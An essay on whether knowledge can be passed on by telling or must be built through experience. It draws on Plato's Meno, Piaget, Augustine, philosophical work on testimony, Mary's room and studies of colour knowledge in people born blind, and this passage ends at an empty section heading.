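# Can knowledge be installed by telling, or must it grow through experience?

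## What it means to install knowledge by telling

Much of what an educated person knows came through words, in lectures, textbooks, advice from older colleagues and the published rules of professional bodies. To install knowledge by telling is to put it into a learner ready-made, as one installs a program on a computer. Philosophers have argued since antiquity over whether this is possible, and psychologists and teachers still do. One side holds that a good explanation can give a learner knowledge as deep as the speaker's own. The other holds that such knowledge grows only from the learner's own repeated experience with a subject, and that words are a poor substitute. Artificial intelligence has its own version of the dispute, since engineers have tried both to write knowledge into programs and to have programs learn it from examples.

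In *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman* (1997), the physicist Richard Feynman uses a class of future science teachers in Brazil to show how teaching by telling can go wrong. He gave the students strips of polaroid, a material that passes only light vibrating in one direction, and asked how they could find that direction from a single strip. Nobody knew, even after he hinted that they should look at the light reflecting off the bay outside. But when he asked about Brewster's angle, they immediately recited the definition: the angle at which light reflecting from a medium with a refractive index is completely polarised, meaning that it all vibrates in one direction. They also knew which direction. They had never connected "a medium with an index" with anything like water, so they were surprised to see that the light from the bay was polarised when he told them to look at it through the polaroid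 and turn the strip.

### The terms

Telling means passing on knowledge in words or other symbols. Direct experience means learning from one's own perception, action and feedback, as when a student turns a strip of polarizing film and watches the glare on water fade.

Deep knowledge is knowledge that a person can use in new situations and partly rebuild after forgetting it. Simply Psychology's *Expository Teaching* gives the example of the area of a triangle. One pupil memorises "half the base times the height", while another sees the triangle as half of a rectangle cut along its diagonal. Both give the same answer when asked for the formula, but the second pupil can also work it out again after forgetting it.

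Transfer is the correct use of what someone has learned on a problem unlike those met in learning, and it is the usual test of deep knowledge. In *Why Direct Instruction Earns a C- in Transfer*, the education researcher Dan Schwartz writes that students often remember their concepts perfectly well but cannot tell which one applies. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead called this "inert knowledge", and it is easy to mistake for forgetting. Even people who can do more than recite can have it. Feynman watched a candidate at an oral examination correctly calculate how far a sheet of material shifts a ray of light passing through it. He then asked him what would happen to the image of something seen through a tilted book made of glass. The same calculation applied, but the candidate gave the rule for a mirror.

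Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people show in what they do but have not put into words, or cannot. A cyclist stays upright without being able to explain how, so they have little to tell a beginner.

Researchers who compare two ways of teaching often report an effect size, which is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. If the standard deviation is 10 points and one group averages 5 points more than the other, the effect size is 0.5. If the scores also follow a bell curve, the average member of the higher-scoring group does better than about 69 per cent of the other group.

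### Three positions

The transmission model assumes that a learner who hears or reads a clear statement of an idea thereby acquires the idea. Few people defend it under that name, but there are good arguments for it. A traveller who hears that the train leaves from platform 3 can act on the news without ever having missed a train. No pupil could rediscover in a lifetime what a school physics course contains. Even in Feynman's audience in Brazil, one professor said he had learned everything by reading alone, during the war, when the teachers had left the university. The educational psychologist David Ausubel (1962) argued that people don't have to discover knowledge personally for it to be meaningful. He blamed rote learning on the misuse of exposition. According to *David Ausubel's Notion of Meaningful Learning*, he thought discovery was mostly cumbersome and slow. But he did not accept a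 pure transmission model, because he required learners to connect new material to something they already knew. The traveller, too, already knows about trains and platforms.

The opposing position, that the learner has to grow the knowledge, owes most to the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. In *Piaget's Theory*, Piaget (1976) argues that people come to know objects by acting on them. They move things, combine them and take them apart, and later carry out the same operations in their heads. He rejects what he describes as the common view, that perception and language give the mind a copy of the world, which intelligence only files and corrects. He describes an eleven-month-old who had once retrieved a ball from under an armchair. When the ball next rolled under a sofa and the child couldn't find it there, the child went back and searched under the armchair. The child lacked the idea of an object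 whose position does not depend on the child's own actions, and Piaget thought that infants have to construct this idea step by step.

Piaget wrote the process of taking in new material as a formula, T + I → AT + E. T is a structure the learner already has, such as a way of sorting objects into two classes. I is the new material, such as more objects to sort. AT is the enlarged structure, perhaps now with four classes, and E is whatever the learner leaves out because the sorting doesn't use it. Piaget called taking in the material assimilation, and the change it forces on the structure accommodation. A spoken sentence would be another example of I. If that is right, listeners get from a lecture only what their existing structures can take in, and two people may come away from the same lecture with quite different ideas.

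Piaget thought learning took more than experience, however. He questioned children about sugar dissolving in water. Before the age of seven or eight, they think the sugar has ceased to exist. Then they come to believe it survives as invisible, weightless grains. At nine or ten they think the grains have weight, and at eleven or twelve that they have volume too. The glass of water looks the same at every age, but children develop the ability to divide a whole into parts in thought and add them up again, which neither looking nor being told gives them.

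Seymour Papert, a mathematician who had worked with Piaget in Geneva, applied the theory in schools. *Situating Constructionism* (Papert and Harel, 1991) starts from constructivism, the theory that learners build new knowledge out of what they already know, and adds that they do this especially well when making something for others to see, whether "a sand castle on the beach or a theory of the universe". Papert's model was an art room he used to pass on his way to a mathematics class in Lexington, Massachusetts. The art pupils carved soap for weeks and had time to try ideas, drop them and look at each other's work, while mathematics pupils generally got small problems that they either solved on the spot or didn't. Papert even said that he could not tell readers what constructionism is, because a definition would trivialise it, and that he could only engage them in experiences, including verbal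 ones. But he also called it silly to regard instruction as bad, and the strongest evidence in the essay is consistent with this. Idit Harel had children spend months making educational software, and the measured benefit was that a teacher's instruction in fractions worked better.

That result is consistent with the remaining position, that telling works once the learner has had the right experience. The psychologists Schwartz and Bransford argue in *A Time for Telling* (1998) that constructivism describes how knowledge grows in someone listening to a lecture as much as in someone running an experiment. It therefore does not by itself favour discovery learning, in which learners work out the idea from problems or experiments with little or no explanation, over explicit instruction, in which a teacher states and demonstrates the idea before the learner practises. Schwartz and Bransford imagine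 a clinic at which the most successful football coach of the decade tells other coaches his secrets. The coaches can use his advice because they have met the problems it solves, but students who have never met those problems can do little with such a speech except memorise it.

Schwartz and Bransford tested the claim by teaching 36 college students new to psychology how people remember routine events, such as a visit to the doctor. Some students spent 80 minutes looking for patterns in simplified experimental data and later heard a half-hour lecture explaining such patterns. Others spent the 80 minutes summarising a textbook chapter and heard the same lecture. The rest worked on the data in both sessions and heard no lecture. A week later, all the students predicted the outcome of an experiment that was new to them. Those who had analysed the data and then heard the lecture made 43.8 per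 cent of the possible predictions from the concepts taught. Those who had summarised the chapter and heard the lecture made 14.6 per cent, and those who had only analysed the data made 16.7 per cent.

A smaller experiment in the same series, with 18 graduate students, supports telling more strongly than the headline figures do. Students who overlooked a pattern in the data and then read about it in a chapter used the idea in their predictions 44 per cent of the time. Students who had not seen the data, but had written the same idea into a summary of the chapter, used it 26 per cent of the time. So the text taught people something they had not found for themselves, provided that they had already worked on related cases. The groups were small and the subject matter narrow, and the experiments left open whether the order of casework and telling matters. Schwartz, Chase and colleagues (2011)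 studied the order with adolescents learning physics in *Practicing versus inventing with contrasting cases*, and concluded that explaining concepts and procedures before problem solving can undermine the learning of deep structure.

### Matuschak's argument that books don't work

The best-known recent attack on the transmission model is *Why books donʼt work* (2019), by Andy Matuschak, a designer of learning tools. It begins with an experience that Matuschak takes to be common. Someone spends six to nine hours reading a serious work of non-fiction, but when the book comes up in conversation, they try to explain it and can't answer a basic question. Sometimes they have forgotten the details. Just as often, they discover that they never understood the book and only felt that they had.

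He then turns to lectures, where people accept the complaint more readily. The format makes sense only if hearing an idea is enough to understand it. Lecturers who reject that assumption usually say that understanding comes later, with the problem sets. Matuschak finds this more plausible, but asks why anyone planning a course on that basis would choose a ninety-minute speech that nobody can pause. His argument is about the form of lectures, and measured comparisons with other teaching are a separate matter. Books rest on the same assumption, and authors similarly reply that readers must really think about what they read. Readers then have to set their own questions, notice their own confusion and decide when to go back. Psychologists call this monitoring of one's own thinking metacognition. Many adults are poor at it, and it uses attention that the subject itself needs, especially when the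 subject is unfamiliar. A printed page also cannot respond to a particular reader's misunderstanding. Textbooks help by adding exercises, but readers still have to choose among them and judge their own results, work that a teacher partly takes over in a course.

Matuschak's conclusion is narrower than his title. He grants that some readers do absorb deep knowledge from books by arguing with the text as they go. He objects that books leave this activity to chance, and he wants new media that build it in.

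Commenters on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, objected that Matuschak had offered almost no evidence that books fail. He says himself that he found no formal studies and can only appeal to intuition. One critic answered that if nobody has studied the question, then nobody knows, and it is premature to explain a failure that may not exist. Several readers said their own experience was different. Another suggested that if people once learned well from lectures and books, students may now lack a habit that made this possible. The objection is fair about how often books fail, but it weakens the account of what a successful reader has to do less, since most of the critics shared that account.

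Matuschak and the physicist Michael Nielsen wrote an online introduction to quantum computing with short memory questions inside the text, 112 of them in the first chapter. Matuschak (2024), in *How Might We Learn?*, reports that they withheld nine of these from some readers, then tested those readers on them a month later. Most readers missed the three hardest questions, about 30 per cent missed the middle three and about 15 per cent missed the easiest three. These results fall well short of the collapse that the 2019 essay described. But these readers had the other practice questions to help them, and the test measured only recall, so it does not show whether people who simply read a book can use what is in it. By 2024 Matuschak had also come to a more moderate view, that the advocates of discovery and the advocates of guidance are each partly right. He thinks plunging into a project is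 enough on its own only when the material is simple enough for what the learner already knows and the work keeps exercising everything important.

### Yudkowsky's regeneration test

In *Truly Part Of You*, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes that people test their knowledge by asking whether they could regenerate it if it vanished from their minds. He starts from the computer scientist Drew McDermott's complaint about early AI programs, which stored statements such as "happiness is a state of mind" as links between labelled tokens. If the English labels were replaced with random symbols, nobody could tell what the program was about. A person who believes that light is waves only because a physicist said so may be no better off. That person would expect nothing different to happen if the physicist had said "little curvy things" instead, and would have to go back and ask again if the knowledge vanished.

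Knowledge can pass this test to different degrees. Yudkowsky thinks he could prove Pythagoras's theorem again if he lost every proof of it. If he also lost the theorem, he would first have to notice that there was something to prove, and if he lost the notion of proof, he is not sure he could reinvent it. He illustrates how this matters for practical competence with a shepherd who drops a pebble into a bucket for each sheep that leaves the fold and takes one out for each that returns. An apprentice who has learned the routine but not the reason for it will not know what to do after dropping in one pebble too many. Yudkowsky applies the same idea to AI and sees "terrible danger" in telling a machine facts that it could not learn for itself.

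The test would be too strict if applied to all knowledge, since nobody can regenerate the date of a battle or a friend's telephone number, but it suits ideas that have reasons behind them. One reader replied that a person who memorises little and derives the rest has compressed knowledge, so a random deletion might be beyond repair. Another answered that depth lies in the connections between ideas, which make repair possible. The test is also hard to carry out, because people cannot delete a memory on purpose. A reader who worked out the quadratic formula again after many years could not say how much faint memories had helped. Teachers and researchers therefore mostly test for transfer.

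### Where knowledge comes from and how a learner takes it in

Yudkowsky accepts learning from other people, but when a thought comes from outside, he advises the learner to "make sure it comes from inside as well". This advice separates where the content comes from and how the learner takes it in, which debates about telling often confuse. The content may come from a teacher or from the world, and the learner may copy it or build it out of things already understood. Ausubel made the same distinction when he wrote that explaining and problem solving can each produce either rote or meaningful learning.

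Learners can copy or build, from a teacher or from the world, and all four combinations occur. The Brazilian students copied from a teacher, and the coaches at the clinic build from one. A child who works out that dissolved sugar must still be somewhere is building from the world. Copying from the world is fairly common in school laboratories, where a pupil can follow the steps and write down the right reading without knowing what it measures. Matuschak's argument against transmissionism is an argument against copying, and it doesn't show that the content must come from somewhere other than a teacher. Learners also don't have to discover knowledge themselves to build it. But the source may still affect whether they copy or build. The physics experiments of Schwartz and colleagues suggest that explaining too early can leave students with a procedure to follow and no reason to look for the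 underlying structure.

To judge any claim that someone has installed knowledge by telling, or has failed to, we therefore need to know exactly what the teacher told the learner, what the learner had already seen, done or worked out that could give the words a meaning, and how anyone tested the depth of the resulting knowledge. A test might ask the learner only to repeat the words, or to connect them to something real, such as the bay.

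## The geometry lesson in Plato's Meno

Plato's *Meno* contains what may be the earliest lesson that a reader can follow question by question. Plato wrote the dialogue in about 385 BC and set it in Athens in 402 BC. Meno, a rich young visitor from Thessaly, asks the philosopher Socrates whether people become virtuous through teaching, through practice or by nature. Socrates answers that he does not even know what virtue is, and asks Meno to tell him. Meno admires the orator Gorgias and has given many speeches on virtue, but Socrates refutes each of his definitions, including one taken from a poet, with a few questions. Like Feynman's students in Brazil, Meno knows the words but can do little with them.

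### The paradox of inquiry

Meno then asks how Socrates can look for virtue if he has no idea what it is, and how he would recognise it if he happened to find it. Socrates turns these questions into a dilemma, which philosophers now call Meno's paradox. If the dilemma holds, inquiry is impossible, because people can't inquire into what they already know, and they can't inquire into what they don't know because they don't know what to look for.

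People do find things out, so something is wrong with the argument. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato*, the mistake is to leave out everything between complete knowledge and complete ignorance. Someone who has lost a key doesn't know where it is but can search for it because they know what it looks like. Meno's question about recognition is harder to dismiss, and it applies to telling as much as to searching. If Gorgias had happened to give Meno the correct definition of virtue, Meno would still have needed a way to tell that it was correct. Otherwise he would have believed it only because someone told him, which is also why he believes the wrong ones.

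Socrates replies that he has heard from priests and priestesses that the soul is immortal, has lived many times and has already learned everything, so what people call learning is recollection. Meno asks Socrates to teach him how this can be. Socrates points out that he has just denied that there is any teaching, and offers to demonstrate on one of Meno's slaves instead.

### Doubling the square

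The slave boy grew up in Meno's household, and Meno is certain that nobody ever taught him geometry. Socrates checks only that the boy speaks Greek. He draws a square with sides two feet long and adds lines through the middle that divide it into four smaller squares. The boy agrees that its area is two times two, or four square feet, and that another square could have twice that area, or eight. Socrates asks how long the sides of the larger square would be.

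The boy says that a square with twice the area would "clearly" have sides twice as long, or four feet. Socrates draws that square, and the boy sees that it contains four copies of the original. Its area is 4 × 4 = 16, but it should be 8. The correct side length must be between two and four feet, so the boy tries three. But 3 × 3 = 9, which is still too big, and this time he says that he does not know.

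Socrates stops to tell Meno that the boy is better off than before. A few minutes earlier he would have announced the wrong answer to anyone who would listen, and now he wants to find the right one. (Whether a failed attempt really does prepare people for an explanation is something that psychologists have since tested.)

For the last step, Socrates puts four of the original squares together to make the large one of sixteen square feet. He draws a diagonal across each of the four so that the diagonals enclose a tilted square in the middle. Each diagonal cuts a square of four square feet in half, leaving a triangle of two square feet inside the tilted square. The tilted square contains four of these triangles, so its area is 4 × 2 = 8 square feet. The side of a square with twice the area is therefore the diagonal of the original square.

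The boy could not have found the length by trying more numbers, because the diagonal is √8 feet long, or about 2.83, and no fraction of whole numbers equals it exactly. Socrates seems to allow for this when he tells the boy he can just point to the line if he would rather not calculate.

### Did Socrates teach him?

Socrates insists throughout that he is only asking questions, and his argument for recollection depends on this. He reasons that because the boy had never studied geometry, answered out of his own head, and ended with a true opinion, the opinion must have been in him all along. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explicitly state the crucial premise that nobody told the boy what to say along the way.

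That premise is doubtful, because a leading question can tell a person as much as a statement. In Benjamin Jowett's translation, the boy speaks eighteen times after Socrates starts on the final figure. Eleven of these replies agree with Socrates, five give a number, one points to a line and one is "I do not understand". Socrates draws the diagonals himself, and nothing the boy says suggests that he would have thought of them.

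In Socrates' defence, the boy does not just follow cues. He sticks to his wrong answer even when Socrates asks a second time whether a line twice as long really gives a square twice as big, and warns him that the figure must be equal on every side. He abandons it only when he sees four squares in the drawing where there should be two. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that the questions are leading and that Socrates eventually shows the boy the answer, but argues that the boy still works out how it follows from things he already believed. This is convincing for the two wrong answers, but less so for the last part of the lesson, where every cue points towards the truth and a boy who understood nothing could have given almost the same replies.

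So the main idea came from a teacher, and it is unclear whether the boy understood it or only copied it. Either way, the lesson doesn't support the theory that he was remembering what his soul had learned in earlier lives. To follow it, he needed to count, multiply small numbers and recognise a half, all of which he could have learned in Meno's house. Socrates himself says he is not fully confident of the theory, and insists only that people do better if they think they ought to look for what they don't know.

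### True opinion and knowledge

Socrates says that the boy so far has only true opinions about the theorem, which have just been stirred up in him "as in a dream". He adds that the boy will have exact knowledge only if someone asks him the same questions many times and in different forms.

Later in the dialogue, Plato uses the road to Larisa, a city in Thessaly, to explain the difference between true opinion and knowledge. A man who has never travelled the road but has a correct opinion about it will guide others there just as well as one who knows the way. Meno wonders why anyone should then value knowledge more. Socrates compares true opinions to the statues of the legendary sculptor Daedalus, which ran away unless tied down. Such opinions are useful while they stay, but they tend to escape until their owner ties them down by working out why they are true.

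The boy could easily lose his opinion. Suppose someone measures the diagonal carelessly, tells him it is three feet long and reminds him that three times three is nine. If he remembers only that the answer was the diagonal, he may well give it up. If he can see that the tilted square is made of four half-squares, he will know that the measurement is wrong. Further questions are meant to give him that understanding, which is similar to what Yudkowsky tests by asking whether a person could regenerate an idea. Socrates also calls this tying down of the opinion "recollection", although earlier he used the word for the whole lesson. If recollection means only working out the reason, his claim that nobody can teach it is more modest and easier to defend.

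Plato invented the boy, so the boy's answers are not evidence of how anyone learns. But in *From ancient Greece to modern education*, Goldin, Pezzatti and colleagues (2011) put Socrates' questions to present-day adults and adolescents. The vast majority made the same mistake as the boy. They followed the argument to the end, but almost half then could not double a square of another size.

Goldin, Pedroncini and Sigman (2017), in *Producing or reproducing reasoning?*, turned the dialogue into a 40-minute lesson for 41 teenagers at a science camp in Patagonia. The teacher asked the class 23 questions, which the pupils answered in writing. Another 40 teenagers spent the time on a quiet activity. The researchers excluded nine taught pupils who could not answer the lesson's last question. Of the rest, 57 per cent could double a square on paper immediately afterwards, and nobody in the untaught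 group could. Those who succeeded got 63 per cent right on four further problems that can be solved with the diagonal, such as halving a square, or doubling a square swimming pool without cutting down the trees at its corners. Pupils who had followed the lesson but could not double the square got 17 per cent right, not reliably better than the 11 per cent in the untaught group.

About 78 per cent of the class would have passed a test that ended where Socrates stops, but fewer than half could use the idea. A single lesson was enough for those who could, and the researchers suspect that they already had the right background. The lesson was close to an ordinary lecture, in which the teacher brought up common wrong answers, such as a side of 4, and showed the class where they led. No comparison group received a plain statement of the theorem and its proof, so the experiment cannot show whether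 the questions did anything that a good explanation would not have done.

### Augustine on words

The Christian philosopher Augustine goes further than Plato. In *De magistro* ("The Teacher"), a dialogue with his son Adeodatus from 389, Augustine argues that nobody learns anything from words. A word is a sign, and a sign is useful only to people who know what it stands for. His example is the rare word *sarabarae* from the Book of Daniel, which is just a noise to people who have never met it. A friend can explain that it means a kind of head covering, but the explanation helps only because they have already seen heads and things that cover them. People therefore have to know a thing before they can learn what the word for it means.

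Adeodatus doubts that anyone can teach without signs. If a man asks what walking is and someone gets up and walks, the questioner may conclude that walking means going exactly that far. Augustine answers with the example of a man who knows nothing about catching birds. The man meets a fowler carrying rods and birdlime, and follows him, wondering what the equipment is for. The fowler notices him watching and catches a bird, which shows the man what he wanted to know without a word. Augustine admits that a slow observer might misunderstand, but it is enough for him that an intelligent one would not. The onlooker has learned how fowlers catch birds, which is different from being able to catch one.

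According to Augustine, words can prompt people to look. People have to use their eyes for visible things, but for truths of reason they look inward, where Christ, the inner teacher, shows them whether what they have heard is true. If a speaker reports that he saw a man flying, his listeners can only believe or disbelieve him, but if he says that wise people are better than fools, they can judge for themselves. Augustine also explains why learners like Meno's slave deny something at first and accept it after a series of questions. They cannot see the whole matter at once, and the questions take them through it in parts. His account relies on God rather than on earlier lives.

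The argument is too strong as a claim about all knowledge. Augustine accepts that he believes but does not know the story in Daniel of the three young men in the furnace, and by that standard nobody knows any history. Words can also describe something unfamiliar by combining familiar things, as the explanation of *sarabarae* does, though they may fail where the listener has never had the relevant experience, as with colour for someone born blind. Nawar, in *Augustine on the Varieties of Understanding*, reports that many scholars follow Myles Burnyeat in reading Augustine more narrowly, as concerned with understanding why things are so. On their reading, he does not deny that a listener may have good grounds for believing a speaker.

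### Does understanding pass from speaker to hearer?

Philosophers today discuss the same problem under the heading of testimony, which covers any case where a hearer relies on what a speaker says. Most think testimony can transmit knowledge, so that a tourist who asks a passer-by the way to the Sears Tower, and gets the right directions, knows the way. Plato would have said that she has only a right opinion. What he called knowledge is closer to what these philosophers call understanding, and they disagree about whether testimony can transmit that too.

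The standard view is that telling people something cannot give them understanding. Duncan Pritchard imagines telling his young son that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. The boy now knows the cause, but he has no idea how wiring could start a fire, so he does not understand why the house burned down. Linda Zagzebski says that understanding "cannot be given to another person at all", except in the sense that a good teacher can sometimes recreate the conditions that produce it. Alison Hills says, more cautiously, that testimony is not usually a good way to gain understanding. She regards understanding as a set of abilities, and Malfatti (2019), in *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?*, illustrates that idea with a football player who believes every word of some advice about penalty kicks but still has to leave the bench and kick the ball.

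Greco asks why, if understanding is a kind of knowledge and testimony transmits knowledge, testimony should not transmit understanding. *Testifying Understanding* (Boyd, 2015) argues that sometimes it does. Boyd agrees that a speaker cannot grasp a connection for the hearer, but argues that hearers sometimes grasp one simply by taking in what the speaker says. This happens when the matter is easy for anyone, or easy for that particular hearer. In Boyd's main example, a baseball pitcher deliberately lets a strong batter walk to first base because the next batter is weaker and the team needs only one more out. A newcomer to baseball may have to think about this for some time, while someone who knows the game would understand it at once. Similarly, an electrician would need only the words "faulty wiring" to understand the fire in Pritchard's example.

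Malfatti argues that the speaker does not even have to understand the subject. She imagines Lilith, a science teacher who privately denies that human activity is warming the planet. Lilith studies the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' scientific body on climate change, and explains their theory accurately to her class. She understands the theory without believing it. According to Malfatti, she does not understand climate change itself, but her pupils can come to understand it through her. Augustine similarly described a speaker who thinks that the soul dies with the body but recites other people's arguments for its immortality to a listener able to see their force. He concluded that such a speaker is not the one who teaches. Lilith's case is also a problem for the idea that understanding passes from one mind to another, because she has no understanding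 of climate change to pass on. Malfatti and Findl, in *Epistemic Authority and the Transmission of Understanding*, nevertheless argue that speakers can transmit understanding, under conditions quite different from those for transmitting knowledge.

The two sides would disagree about a pupil whose teacher tells her the whole explanation that Socrates drew out of the slave boy. The teacher says that the square on the diagonal is twice as large as the original because the diagonal cuts the original into two equal triangles, and the square on the diagonal is made of four of them. The pupil trusts the teacher and can repeat this. Both sides would accept that she knows that the square is double, and she can also state the reason.

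For Zagzebski, the pupil begins to understand when her own mind connects the triangles with the two areas. The teacher can draw a diagram but cannot guarantee that she will make the connection. According to Hills, the pupil must then be able to follow the explanation, put it in her own words, draw the conclusion from the reason, and supply the reason when given only the conclusion. She must also be able to do the last two in a similar case, such as explaining why joining the midpoints of a square's sides produces a square with half the area. On Boyd's view, a pupil who is comfortable with areas and halves may gain understanding directly from testimony, as soon as she takes in the teacher's sentence. A younger child who cannot picture the triangles would get only knowledge from the same sentence. Malfatti's argument concerns scientific theories, but if it carries over to geometry, a teacher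 who understood the proof could produce this understanding while doubting the theorem.

Both sides therefore agree that the pupil has to make the connection herself, but they disagree about whether the teacher's words can still be a direct source of what she gains. Boyd points out that hearers also need suitable concepts to gain knowledge from testimony, and nobody thinks this makes testimony an indirect source of knowledge. But the two cases are not quite alike, because the pupil can rely on the teacher to judge whether the theorem is true but has to see for herself why four triangles make twice as much as two, even if she sees it instantly.

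Boyd's view also needs a way to predict what will be easy for whom. Otherwise it amounts to saying that testimony gives understanding to the people who understand it. In Patagonia the whole class heard the same lesson and most students answered its last question correctly, but the researchers found out who had understood only when they handed out another square.

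## What people born blind know about colour

Colour is the usual example of something that words cannot teach. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), John Locke describes a studious blind man who used books and friends to learn what the names of colours meant, and who boasted that he understood scarlet. When a friend asked what scarlet was, he said it was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke thought nobody could do better from a definition alone, because a definition lists simpler ideas that the hearer already has, and the idea of scarlet has no simpler parts. A description could teach the same man the shape of a statue, because he already knows shapes by touch.

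In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume called sensations and feelings "impressions" and the fainter versions we think with "ideas". He argued that every simple idea copies an earlier impression, so people born blind have no idea of colour, and nobody can properly imagine the taste of a pineapple before tasting one. He allowed that someone who had seen every shade of blue but one could notice the gap in the series and imagine the missing shade. He thought this single exception too unusual to matter, but it means that people can sometimes work out an experience they have never had from others like it.

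The blind man's answer was also better than Locke allowed. Spence and Di Stefano (2026) report in *Aligning sensations* that writers have matched the trumpet with scarlet far more often than any other instrument with any other colour. Wassily Kandinsky and Oscar Wilde both made this match. Perhaps people find both the sound and the colour rousing, or perhaps trumpets remind them of soldiers parading in scarlet uniforms. A blind man could have picked up either association from conversation, and so learned something true about scarlet, though not what it looks like.

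### Mary's room

In 1982 the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. From black-and-white books and television, she has learned every physical fact about colour, including exactly what happens in the eyes and brain of someone looking at a ripe tomato. Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato for herself. Jackson thought she would obviously learn what it is like to see red. Since she already knew all the physical facts, he concluded that what she learned was a fact of another kind, and that physicalism, the view that everything is physical, is false.

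Daniel Dennett denied that Mary would learn anything from seeing colour. In his version, somebody tries to trick her with a bright blue banana. She isn't fooled, because she knows enough about her own brain to recognise the reactions that blue causes in it. It is hard to say whether he is right, since nobody has ever known that much about their own brain.

Most philosophers accept that Mary learns something, but many deny that it is a new fact. Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis held that she gains abilities: she can now recognise, remember and imagine red. On this view, her lessons could not give her these abilities, just as reading a manual cannot teach someone to ride a bicycle. Earl Conee objected that Mary would know what red is like while she was staring at the tomato, even if she could not imagine it. He thought that she gains acquaintance with red, much as someone who has read everything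 about Venice may learn no new facts by going there but comes to know the city. Other philosophers say that Mary learns an old fact under a new concept, as a person who knows that there is water in a glass may later learn that there is H₂O in it. She could already think about the experience of red as a state of the brain, and now she can also think about it as the experience she is having. Defenders of this view still have to explain why no lesson could have given her the concept.

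Jackson himself had given up the argument by the late 1990s. He had held that the felt quality of an experience has no effect on the physical world, but then that quality could not be what makes Mary say she has learned something. He came to think that she acquires a new way of representing the world, along with the abilities Lewis described, and that her sense of having discovered a new fact is an illusion.

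All of them except Dennett, then, agree that Mary's lessons leave something out, but they do not tell us how much of what sighted people know about colour depends on what is missing. Mary is a poor guide to that, partly because no real lessons could be as good as hers. She has also seen more than Locke's blind man. *Temperature, Color and the Brain*, a reply to Jackson, points out that many scientists count black, white and grey as colours. In a well-lit room Mary sees them with her cones, the same cells in the eye that other people use to see red.

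### What blind adults know about animals

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested 20 adults who had been blind from birth and two groups of sighted adults to find out how blind people learn what things look like. If blind people remember what sighted people tell them, such as that elephants are grey, they should do best on the features that are easiest to put into words. Alternatively, they may infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Anyone who knows that robins and swans are birds can infer that they have wings and feathers, but not that swans are white.

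The participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The researchers asked sighted participants to describe their piles, and calculated the chance that two descriptions picked at random would use the same words. This chance is the sum of n(n − 1) over all the different labels, divided by N(N − 1), where n is the number of times people used a particular label and N is the total for all labels. The score is 1 if ten people all say "white", and 40/90, or about 0.44, if five say "white" and five say "pale".

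The table gives these scores, followed by the average correlation between one person's piles and those of the sighted group. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relation.

| Sorted by | Agreement in wording | Sighted person with sighted group | Blind person with sighted group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Skin texture | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Colour | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.12 |

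Blind and sighted people disagreed most about colour, even though it was the easiest feature to describe. For shape, the hardest to describe, the difference between the groups was small enough to be due to chance. Sighted people put the polar bear, the sheep and the swan together as white animals, and the pig and the flamingo together as pink ones. Blind people made no such piles. Unlike sighted people, they tended to put biologically related animals together even when sorting by colour.

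The blind participants' mistakes also suggest that they were reasoning from the kind of animal. Half of them said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do, while almost all the sighted participants said skin. When they had to pick the odd one out in shape from a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich, 63 per cent of the blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that is not a bird. Most sighted participants chose the parrot, because it lacks the long neck and legs. In one case, reasoning from kind worked better than looking. Sharks have scales that are too fine to see easily, and 55 per cent of the blind participants said that sharks, being fish, have scales, while three quarters of the sighted participants said skin.

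One weakness of the argument from wording is that people don't always say what is easy to say. Sighted parents may rarely mention that polar bears are white if everyone can see it. Kim and colleagues knew of no evidence that people talk less about the colours of animals than about their shapes. But Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero Melis (2019) replied with an analysis of large collections of text, and argued that sighted people's language does not help blind people learn typical animal colours. If so, the blind participants did badly on colour because nobody had told them much about it. Locke's explanation also remains possible. A sighted person who hears that polar bears are white can connect the word with a remembered colour, while a blind person can connect it only with other words. Neither explanation accounts for the idea that hippos are furry, however, so the evidence for inference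 about shape and texture is stronger than the evidence about why colour is difficult.

### Why bananas are alike and cars are not

Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and two colleagues looked at colour more closely in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021). *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes their three experiments with 20 blind and 19 sighted adults. When asked for a common colour of bananas, nearly all the sighted participants said yellow, but only half of the blind participants did.

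The researchers also asked how likely two objects of the same kind were to have the same colour. Both groups thought this likely for natural things, such as two strawberries, and for manufactured things whose colour has a purpose, such as two stop signs. They thought it less likely for two books or two cars. The blind participants distinguished between natural and manufactured things a little less sharply than the sighted participants did.

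Someone might have told the blind participants that strawberries are all the same colour, so the researchers asked about invented objects that nobody had seen or heard described. Participants imagined an unknown civilisation on a remote island, with objects such as a green gem that the islanders use for power and a yellow device for spraying chemicals around the home. They then guessed whether the next object of the same kind would have the same colour. Blind and sighted participants gave nearly identical patterns of answers, so the blind participants' understanding transferred to unfamiliar objects.

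Their explanations were similar too. About a third of each group explained the colours of natural things by a process, such as photosynthesis making plants green, and about a third said that those things just are that way. For objects like stop signs, roughly half of each group mentioned convention and a quarter mentioned visibility.

Bedny told the National Eye Institute in *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021) that these results suggest talk gives blind people an understanding of colour more effectively than it gives them arbitrary facts. We might expect the opposite, but Yudkowsky's regeneration test helps to explain the finding. Someone who forgets whether stop signs share a colour can work it out again from what the signs are for, but can't work out the colour of a banana by reasoning.

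Blind people can learn facts about colour, and most know that school buses are yellow, but they may not use such facts much. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* cites an experiment by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants correctly named the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour to sort the same foods into groups. That is close to what Whitehead called inert knowledge, although a person who never sees colours has little reason to sort by them.

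### Inference or statistics?

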